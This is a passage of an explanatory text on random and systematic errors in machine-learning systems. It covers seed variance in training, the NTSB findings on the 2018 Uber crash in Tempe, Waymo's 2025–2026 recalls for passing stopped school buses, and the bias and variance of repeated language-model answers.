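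Finally, developers can train with several seeds and report the spread and the worst result for each stress test. One good model shows only that the procedure can produce a good model. If a fifth of seeds give a bad detector, three training runs have a 49% chance of producing at least one, and ten runs have an 89% chance.

Few researchers compare results across several seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, more than half of which used seeds in potentially risky ways, including 24 that relied on a single fixed seed. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), such comparisons are rare for large models because even fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is expensive.

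When a manufacturer retrains its model for an update, it draws a new seed, so the stress tests of the old version no longer show how the new one behaves. The spread across seeds indicates how much the behavior could change. If the product never changes, the manufacturer can test the one model it sells and reasonably ignore how the rejected models would have behaved.

### How much depends on the choice of stress test

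A wide spread on a stress test can be an artefact of a small test set. For yes-or-no tasks, Jordan shows that if the models are equally good and their combined votes are well calibrated (when 30% of them choose an answer, it is right about 30% of the time), then

variance of measured accuracy ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test cases)

At an error rate of 20%, the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points for 10,000 patients and 3.2 points for 100. A subgroup of 100 patients would therefore have ten times the spread of the full test, even if the seed made no real difference to any patient group. Researchers need to subtract this noise, as Jordan did for the sketches, before they attribute the spread to underspecification.

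The result also depends on the condition being tested. Heavily pixelated photographs may not resemble anything a deployed camera will record. For a safety argument, the relevant stress tests represent conditions in the operational design domain, and a large spread between models outside that domain may be harmless.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice matters for language models. They fine-tuned models on 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They then tested the models on SNLI and on seven other datasets for the same task. The table shows the average accuracy and its spread over three training runs for the largest model in each of the two families (32 and 30 billion parameters). Guessing would score 50%.

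| Test | OLMo2 32B | OPT 30B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as the training data) | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 96.1 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI | 84.1 ± 5.1 | 86.0 ± 3.9 |
| SciTail | 60.7 ± 5.8 | 76.8 ± 2.3 |
| HANS | 66.7 ± 2.7 | 58.8 ± 5.6 |
| PAWS | 69.6 ± 0.9 | 49.7 ± 4.1 |

Testing OLMo2 only on PAWS would suggest that the training run makes little difference, while testing it only on SciTail would suggest the opposite. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether a model that does unusually well on one of these tests, given its score on the training task, does well on the others too. Depending on the model and the pair of tests, it sometimes did well on the other test and sometimes did worse, so passing one stress test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

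### Does the effect persist in large pretrained models?

The table suggests that pretraining on vast amounts of text does not remove the effect. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and 128 examples constrain the model's behavior much less than a large training set would.

Other studies find that larger models depend less on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced some of their final layers with random numbers. They then trained 80 versions of each on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the smaller models learned to give valid multiple-choice answers and others almost never did, while all the larger models learned to. With fewer questions in the mixture, the larger models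 split in the same way. The larger model therefore needed fewer questions to learn reliably, but its size did not remove the role of chance.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten fully retrained versions of each of five Pythia language models. Some of the smallest never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten versions did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 training runs of models in these sizes, also reports highly consistent training, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Agreement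 was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, so the seed may still matter for unusual inputs.

Experiments that vary only the fine-tuning seed may underestimate the problem, because all the models share the same pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models, which rate a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data, but two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

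Pretraining a large model repeatedly is expensive, so there is little evidence of how much the results vary between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three complete training runs of a 3-billion-parameter language model. The model's average score on a range of tasks varied by only 0.5 percentage points, while its score on a grammar test varied by 1.6. The training method being studied appeared to lower the grammar score with one seed and raise it with another. If one seed in five produced a serious weakness, a study with three runs would miss it about half the time.

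## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

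The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 107 metres, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Its classification kept changing, which looks like random error. But the software predicted her path with fixed rules, and these gave a wrong prediction for every class it assigned to her.

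### From detection to impact

The system combined radar, cameras and lidar, and sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB compiled this timeline from the car's recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response to Herzberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | None |
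| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
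| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The car had been travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had begun to slow for a right turn on its route, not in response to her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How the software predicted her path

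According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its assumed goal and its earlier positions. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was about 115 metres from the nearest one. It could still have predicted her path from her observed speed and direction, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian.

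Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using its earlier positions, and the current position alone does not show which way an object is moving. So each time Herzberg's class switched between "vehicle" and "other", the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build a short history of positions, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction had her continuing to walk into the car's lane.

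The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact because Herzberg was already in the car's lane, not because it had predicted her path correctly. It classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

### Why the errors did not average out

Tracking an object over time normally protects against random errors, because one bad frame matters little among many good ones. Discarding the history removed this protection whenever the classification was unstable. As an invented example, suppose a program needs ten frames to work out which way someone is walking, and the person's class has a one-in-five chance of changing from one frame to the next. After ten frames, a program that keeps the history always has enough data. A program that discards the history at every change has enough only if the class stayed the same nine times in a row, and the probability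 of that is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

The software might have assigned the classes in another order if the sensor readings had been slightly different, but any sequence of "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" would have led to the same kind of wrong prediction. The failure to predict Herzberg's path was therefore systematic, even if the individual changes of class were random. The triggering condition was a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk whom the software did not consistently recognise as a pedestrian.

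This conclusion rests on the system's design, since neither NTSB document reports a test of the old software on similar crossings. It is less clear why the system misclassified the pedestrian than why its predictions were wrong. In one passage, the NTSB attributes both errors to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but that classifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The misclassification may have had a systematic cause of its own, such as too few training examples of people pushing bicycles, but neither document describes the training data.

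### What test scores would have shown

Detection scores usually count an object as found if the detector's box overlaps the true box enough. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) cites a benchmark that requires an overlap of 0.5 for a pedestrian, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Uber's software detected and tracked Herzberg, so a score that didn't depend on how the software classified her would probably have counted most of the 5.6 seconds as a success.

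A stricter score also requires the correct class. At ten frames a second, it would have counted 56 errors, but it would not have shown whether they were scattered or consecutive, as with detectors A and B. Neither score measures what the software does with its classifications, so neither could have shown that the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the crash to argue for requirements that span several frames. One example requires the software to assign a class to a new object within one second and keep it until the object disappears. Uber's software would have violated this requirement 4.2 seconds before impact, when it changed Herzberg's class from "other" to "vehicle". Software that consistently classified her as a vehicle would have met the requirement but still expected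 her to continue along her lane. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that metrics should also consider how vulnerable other road users are. A test of the predicted paths would have addressed the actual fault more directly, provided it included people crossing away from crosswalks.

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 independent runs without a death are compatible with a rate of up to one death in about 17,000 runs. The record also reflects the car and its operator together, because an operator who braked for a pedestrian could have prevented a crash that would have exposed the fault.

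Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for such pedestrians, but did not design its software to account for jaywalking.

### The second without braking

When the software detected the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left to stop. Stopping in time from 43 mph required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², but Uber had limited its system to 7 m/s². In such emergencies, the system also held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

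After the one-second delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even if braking harder would make the impact less severe. It sounded no alarm when the delay began, although its design relied on the operator to act during that second.

A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered less than the late prediction. The system could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its maximum. Even if it had started braking at once, the car would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. With a correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact, the car would have had 74 metres to stop, which requires a moderate deceleration of about 2.7 m/s².

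### The operator, the Volvo's own brakes and Uber's safety culture

The wrong classification was an error in one component. It need not have led to a crash, since a car should also avoid bicycles and unknown objects. The whole system failed because the path prediction, the braking rules and the operator all failed to compensate for the error.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. For 34% of the time the car was moving, she had been looking down towards where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

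The NTSB described this distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A low failure rate can therefore weaken the human supervision meant to catch the remaining failures.

Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB listed inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight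 of testing.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

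These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model of car on a track by sending a dummy with a bicycle across its path. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) uses the crash to illustrate how to model responsibility for systems that rely on AI. According to the paper, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court.

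### Uber's changes and the NTSB's recommendations

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms at these low speeds, which is little evidence of how the system would behave at 45 mph.

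Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on during autonomous driving, put a second operator back in the car, and added a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The company set up a separate safety department as well.

Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. Because this version classified her correctly, the simulation did not test whether keeping her earlier positions would have prevented the crash if her classification had kept changing. It showed only that the new software could handle a case its developers already knew about.

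The NTSB made six recommendations:

- Uber should finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.
- Arizona should require companies to apply before they test automated vehicles, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators.
- Arizona should have a group of experts evaluate these applications.
- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
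- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, should make companies submit the safety self-assessments that were then voluntary.
- NHTSA should evaluate these assessments and determine whether they include adequate safeguards.

Aurora (2021), the self-driving company that now owns Uber's former group, published an interview in which the NTSB's chairman discussed closing the recommendation to Uber with the rare rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives a later closing date for the Uber recommendation, April 2024. It lists the recommendation to the state administrators' association as closed in December 2020 but gives no closing date for the recommendations to Arizona and NHTSA.

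NHTSA (2020) declined to make the self-assessments mandatory. It argued that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety, and that developers had not yet agreed on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective.

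## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs taxis in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles this way by the end of June. It estimated that they had been in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been.

Yet from September 2025 some of these cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Traffic law requires drivers to wait while a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from its side. None of the reported incidents led to a known collision, so the crash figures do not include them.

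### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates, then compares that estimate with its own record. It counts every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault. The last two columns below are approximate and are calculated from the published percentages and numbers of avoided crashes.

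| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,025 | 185 |

If the estimate for human drivers is exact, three serious crashes are compatible with a true reduction of 85% to 99%, so chance cannot explain the difference. Combining deaths with serious injuries gives more events to compare, because deaths alone are much rarer.

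The human crash rate is harder to estimate. Waymo (2025) lists data files with a "dynamic" benchmark, which adjusts human crash rates for where in each city its cars drive. Those files used human crash data from 2022, so they would miss any later change in how safely people drive. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it does not show how Waymo's cars compare with sober, attentive ones.

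Quartz (2026) summarises other criticisms that the Los Angeles Times reported: Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, severe crashes are few, and much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The research has passed peer review, and Waymo must report crashes to federal authorities. But no national rule requires it to report mileage, so outsiders depend on the company's own mileage figures to calculate crash rates.

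The human benchmark covers the same areas as Waymo's cars, so the restriction to mapped roads limits how well the result applies to other places more than it undermines the result itself. The small crash counts matter most for individual cities. Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A driver as safe as the average human would have a 30% chance of the same record, and by the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be up to 2.5 times the human rate. Waymo's lower rates of airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta were statistically significant.

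In the same post, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute said that consistent results across locations support the conclusions. Counting crashes regardless of fault may understate how well the cars drive. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes when the total stood at 96 million miles. The one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a crash in Austin in which a wheel came off, a mechanical failure unrelated to the driving software.

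### The software change of August 2025

Waymo explained the school-bus fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Its cars had long been designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, and to move if they were in the way of one.

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The software could wrongly determine that a Waymo car stopped or stopping for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

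The older feature caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. A test of the new method alone might not have revealed the problem, even if it measured predictions accurately, because the harm came from how another part of the software used them. Waymo does not say whether the new predictions were more accurate on average, or whether they came from a trained network. As in the Tempe crash, the car detected what was in front of it and then acted on a wrong prediction.

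Under ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency. Nothing had broken, and all 3,067 recalled cars had the same flawed software. The cars drove on only "in certain circumstances", so the triggering condition was more specific than the presence of a stopped school bus. The failures could look random from the outside, because one car might wait properly and the next leave too early, even though both ran the same software.

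The main dates in late 2025 were as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo releases the changed software |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| September 22 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early |
| September 25 | A Waymo car receives the first of 12 citations for this behaviour |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the cause and develop a fix |
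| October 17 | The regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to deploy the fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs it on all affected cars |
| November 14 | A car receives the last of the 12 citations |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

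Waymo owns all the recalled cars and had already updated their software, so the recall took none of them off the road. The filing mainly put the defect and the repair on record. The update made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. It also included other improvements to their behaviour around school buses.

### Field monitoring and cameras on buses

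Waymo found the fault without a crash. It identified the first known case, which led to no citation, through field monitoring, the routine review of what its cars do on the road. In October, its engineers found the cause while analysing an increased rate of cars passing extended stop arms.

A rise in the rate of a specific event can expose a systematic error long before crashes do. Suppose a fleet passes an average of one stopped school bus a month, and then passes six in a month. If the underlying rate had not changed, the probability of six or more would be about 1 in 1,700. Even if there were no crashes in either month, the engineers would have good reason to look for a common cause, and the cars' recordings could help them find it.

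This works only if someone has decided to count the event and the system can recognise it. If a car wrongly registers a bus's signals as inactive, its log may show a legal manoeuvre. An outside record avoids this problem. In Austin, according to Education Week (2026), cameras mounted on school buses recorded the violations, and the district reported them to the police. A city without such cameras could have as many violations but detect far fewer, so comparisons between cities are unreliable.

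The federal investigation also began with outside evidence, which NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) identifies as media reports. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it past the stop arm. School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing* dates the video to September 22, the day of Waymo's first known case, though the video may show a different event.

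Monitoring also finds a fault only after the public has been exposed to it. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one incident the Austin school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

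On January 12, 2026, about two months after the repair, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus for a different reason. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), this happened just before 8 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The bus had stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction, its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

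The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance service, whose workers advise its cars. While it waited, another human driver went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

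The November repair addressed a software error that made a car move because it was wrongly classified as being in the way. That repair might not help when a human assistant tells the car that the signals are off. Both errors had the same outcome, but preventing the second might require better recognition of the signals, a clearer view for the assistant, or a rule that the car must not proceed on one person's answer.

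The wrong answer could itself be a random error, if the assistant made a slip that a colleague would not have made, or a systematic one, if the video or the wording of the question made the mistake likely for anyone. Waymo could check by showing the same recording and question to 50 assistants. If only one answered "No", asking a second assistant would prevent most such errors, but if 30 did, the second assistant would often repeat the mistake, and Waymo would need to change the display or the question. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

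The Waymo car behaved better than the five human drivers on that street until it received the wrong answer, and a human driver in its place might not have stopped at all. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. But one incident is not enough to estimate how often either people or Waymo cars do so, because nobody selected it at random and the NTSB lists only vehicles that passed the bus, although the Waymo car stopped first.

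### Incidents after the repair

The Austin school district documented 19 incidents in the autumn of 2025. The Robot Report says that, according to the district's letter to Waymo, five of them came after the company had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The update did not reach the whole fleet until November 17, so some of the cars in those five incidents, all in November, may not yet have had it. By December 1 every car had the update, but CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another violation that day. By late January the Austin total was at least 24, according to The Verge Today, including one on January 19 in which children were waiting to cross the road to their bus.

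The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off students. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service. A suspension would have kept the cars away from most stopped school buses while engineers confirmed the repair worked. It would also have left passengers to find other transport, much of it with human drivers, who sometimes pass buses too. Still, Waymo could have limited the suspension to a few hours on school days, and the violation on December 1 suggests its confidence in the repair was premature.

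On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three-quarters of the cars the company owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when the repair was supposedly complete. The agency will examine the repair and the causes of the later incidents.

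Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) could not verify this, and notes that a query is not a finding that the repair failed. The regulator treats the total number of incidents as confidential. The query was still open in mid-November 2026.

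Both statements can be true. Most of the known incidents could have happened after the repair but before April 2026. The repair may still have helped even if most incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the nine school months that followed, 60% of the incidents would have come after the repair, although the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds.

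The absence of citations since March is meaningful evidence that violations have become rarer, if police and school districts have kept issuing citations as before. Waymo's cars received the 12 citations in the recall report within about seven weeks. At that rate, they would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November 2026. Since they received none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 on the expected number for that period, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it, and Waymo's first known case in 2025 did not lead to one, so incidents could have continued without citations.

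Judging the repair requires knowing what caused the later incidents. If cars were still trying to get out of the bus's way, the repair was incomplete. If remote assistants had given wrong answers, as on January 12, the repair may have worked as intended but left a second fault in place. Engineers need to know which it was because a better prediction method could address only the first problem, and new instructions for assistants only the second.

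NHTSA is also investigating a collision on January 23, 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) lists one injury, which Education Week describes as minor. The collision did not involve a car passing a stopped school bus, so it is not evidence about this fault or its repair.

### Flooded lanes and freeway construction zones

Waymo recalled its software twice more in 2026 for failures in particular conditions. The first of these recalls covered 3,791 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on April 20 a car without passengers came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard, water that might be too deep to cross, but responded wrongly by only slowing down and driving on.

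The same day, Waymo restricted its service, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This narrowed the operational design domain and made the triggering condition less likely, but it did not change how a car would respond to a flood. Such a restriction is quick to introduce but depends on predicting where the water will be. In May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

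The second recall covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognize closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

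Thirteen events on three days would be unlikely if each car had erred independently. Cars with the same software that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so one unusual road layout can produce several failures within hours. A larger fleet then puts more cars in that situation without making each one less likely to fail, but it also gives the company more chances to notice the pattern early.

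The April measures did not prevent the failures in May. The two groups of events differed in place and layout. Waymo said that in the later group the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, in which a reasonable goal (not blocking a bus) overrode a more important one. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, began installing new software on June 16, and started to return to freeways on June 25. The update improved recognition of construction zones, corrected the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone.

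Both 2026 recalls cover driving systems going back to March 2022, so the weaknesses behind them may have been present through most of the mileage in Waymo's crash statistics. The school-bus recall covers only software from August 2025 onward, because that fault arrived with a single update. More than a third of the 270 million miles were driven before July 2025, when that software did not yet exist.

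### What the crash rate shows about rare conditions

Waymo's crash rate is strong evidence about the overall risk of serious crashes in its five cities. It measures injuries on public roads, which matter more than a detector's score on a test set, and it includes any crashes that these faults caused. A city deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall should give it considerable weight.

It gives much less information about school buses, because cars seldom meet one that has stopped. The share of miles that involve passing or waiting for a stopped school bus is not public, but suppose it is 1 in 10,000. Average human drivers would be expected to have 58 serious crashes over the whole distance, and about 0.006 on those miles. If Waymo's cars were 100 times as dangerous there as an average human driver is overall, they would be expected to have about 0.6 serious crashes near buses. The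 chance of having none would still be 56%, and the overall reduction would fall only from 95% to about 94%.

Even Waymo's narrower figures do not show how safely its cars handle stopped school buses. The company reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but that average includes adults at ordinary crossings as well as children near buses. Austin and Atlanta, where school districts reported these incidents, account for only about 30 million miles, or 11% of the total.

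Passing a bus illegally usually causes no crash, since a child has to be in the car's path and the car has to fail to avoid the child. Waymo stressed in its recall report that its sensors and collision avoidance remained fully functional while a car drove past a bus. They provide a second layer of protection and may be why nobody was hurt. But the stop rule exists partly because a child can run out from behind a bus too late for anyone to brake. A few dozen known incidents without a collision do not rule out a considerable risk. Even if 50 cars had passed buses independently without hitting anyone, the upper bound on the risk of a collision would be about 6% per incident.

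In the statement announcing the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited a rate of pedestrian injury crashes twelve times lower than that of human drivers, but said that high safety standards also mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

A more useful measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which a car drives on illegally. In its letter of December 3, 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The 24 incidents in Austin would mean a failure rate of 1% if they came from 2,400 encounters, but 0.01% if they came from 240,000. Bus cameras could supply a comparable rate for human drivers if the district also counted the drivers who stopped. Regulators could then compare the rates before and after each software update without waiting for a car to hit a child.

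## Language models asked the same question many times

Waymo could find out whether a wrong answer was a slip by showing the same recording to 50 remote assistants. Developers can run the same kind of test on a language model far more cheaply. The model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. An unchanged model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

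A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable piece, yet answers can still vary. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this to details of the hardware and its workload. For example, computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two pieces are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the software takes, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

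If a developer asks a model the same question 30 times and 10 answers are wrong, the error is random across runs. If all 30 runs give the same wrong answer, the error is systematic, and only someone who knows the correct answer will notice it.

### Bias and variance in multiple-choice answers

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs to measure how much of a model's error is scatter. The squared-error formula for the pedestrian's distance took an average over training sets. Here the model stays fixed, and the average is over its repeated answers.

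Their main formula applies to multiple-choice questions. In each run, the model gives every option c a probability f(c). The error of that run is −ln f(correct), which is 0 if the model is certain of the correct option and grows as its probability shrinks. The typical answer, m, is the geometric mean of the runs, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The average error then splits exactly into two parts:

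average of −ln f(correct) = −ln m(correct) + average of D(m‖f)

The first part is the bias, the error of the typical answer. The second is the variance. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(m‖f) = Σ m(c) · ln[m(c) / f(c)]

It is zero if the two sets are identical, so a model that always gives the same probabilities has no variance.

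In an invented example, two models each answer a question with two options twice.

| | Probability given to the correct option | Bias | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 42% |
| Model Y | 0.3 both times | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 0% |

The models have the same error, but model X's answers change between runs, while model Y favours the wrong option every time. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". For a whole test, they divide the summed variance over all questions by the total error.

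The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question in most experiments. For two tests of knowledge, GPQA (difficult science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), they preceded each question with ten different sets of worked examples in turn and drew three answers with each set. The variance they measured therefore includes the effect of the examples as well as the randomness of each draw. If one set of examples always led to a wrong answer, the error would be systematic because it recurs under a fixed condition, but this method would count it as variance.

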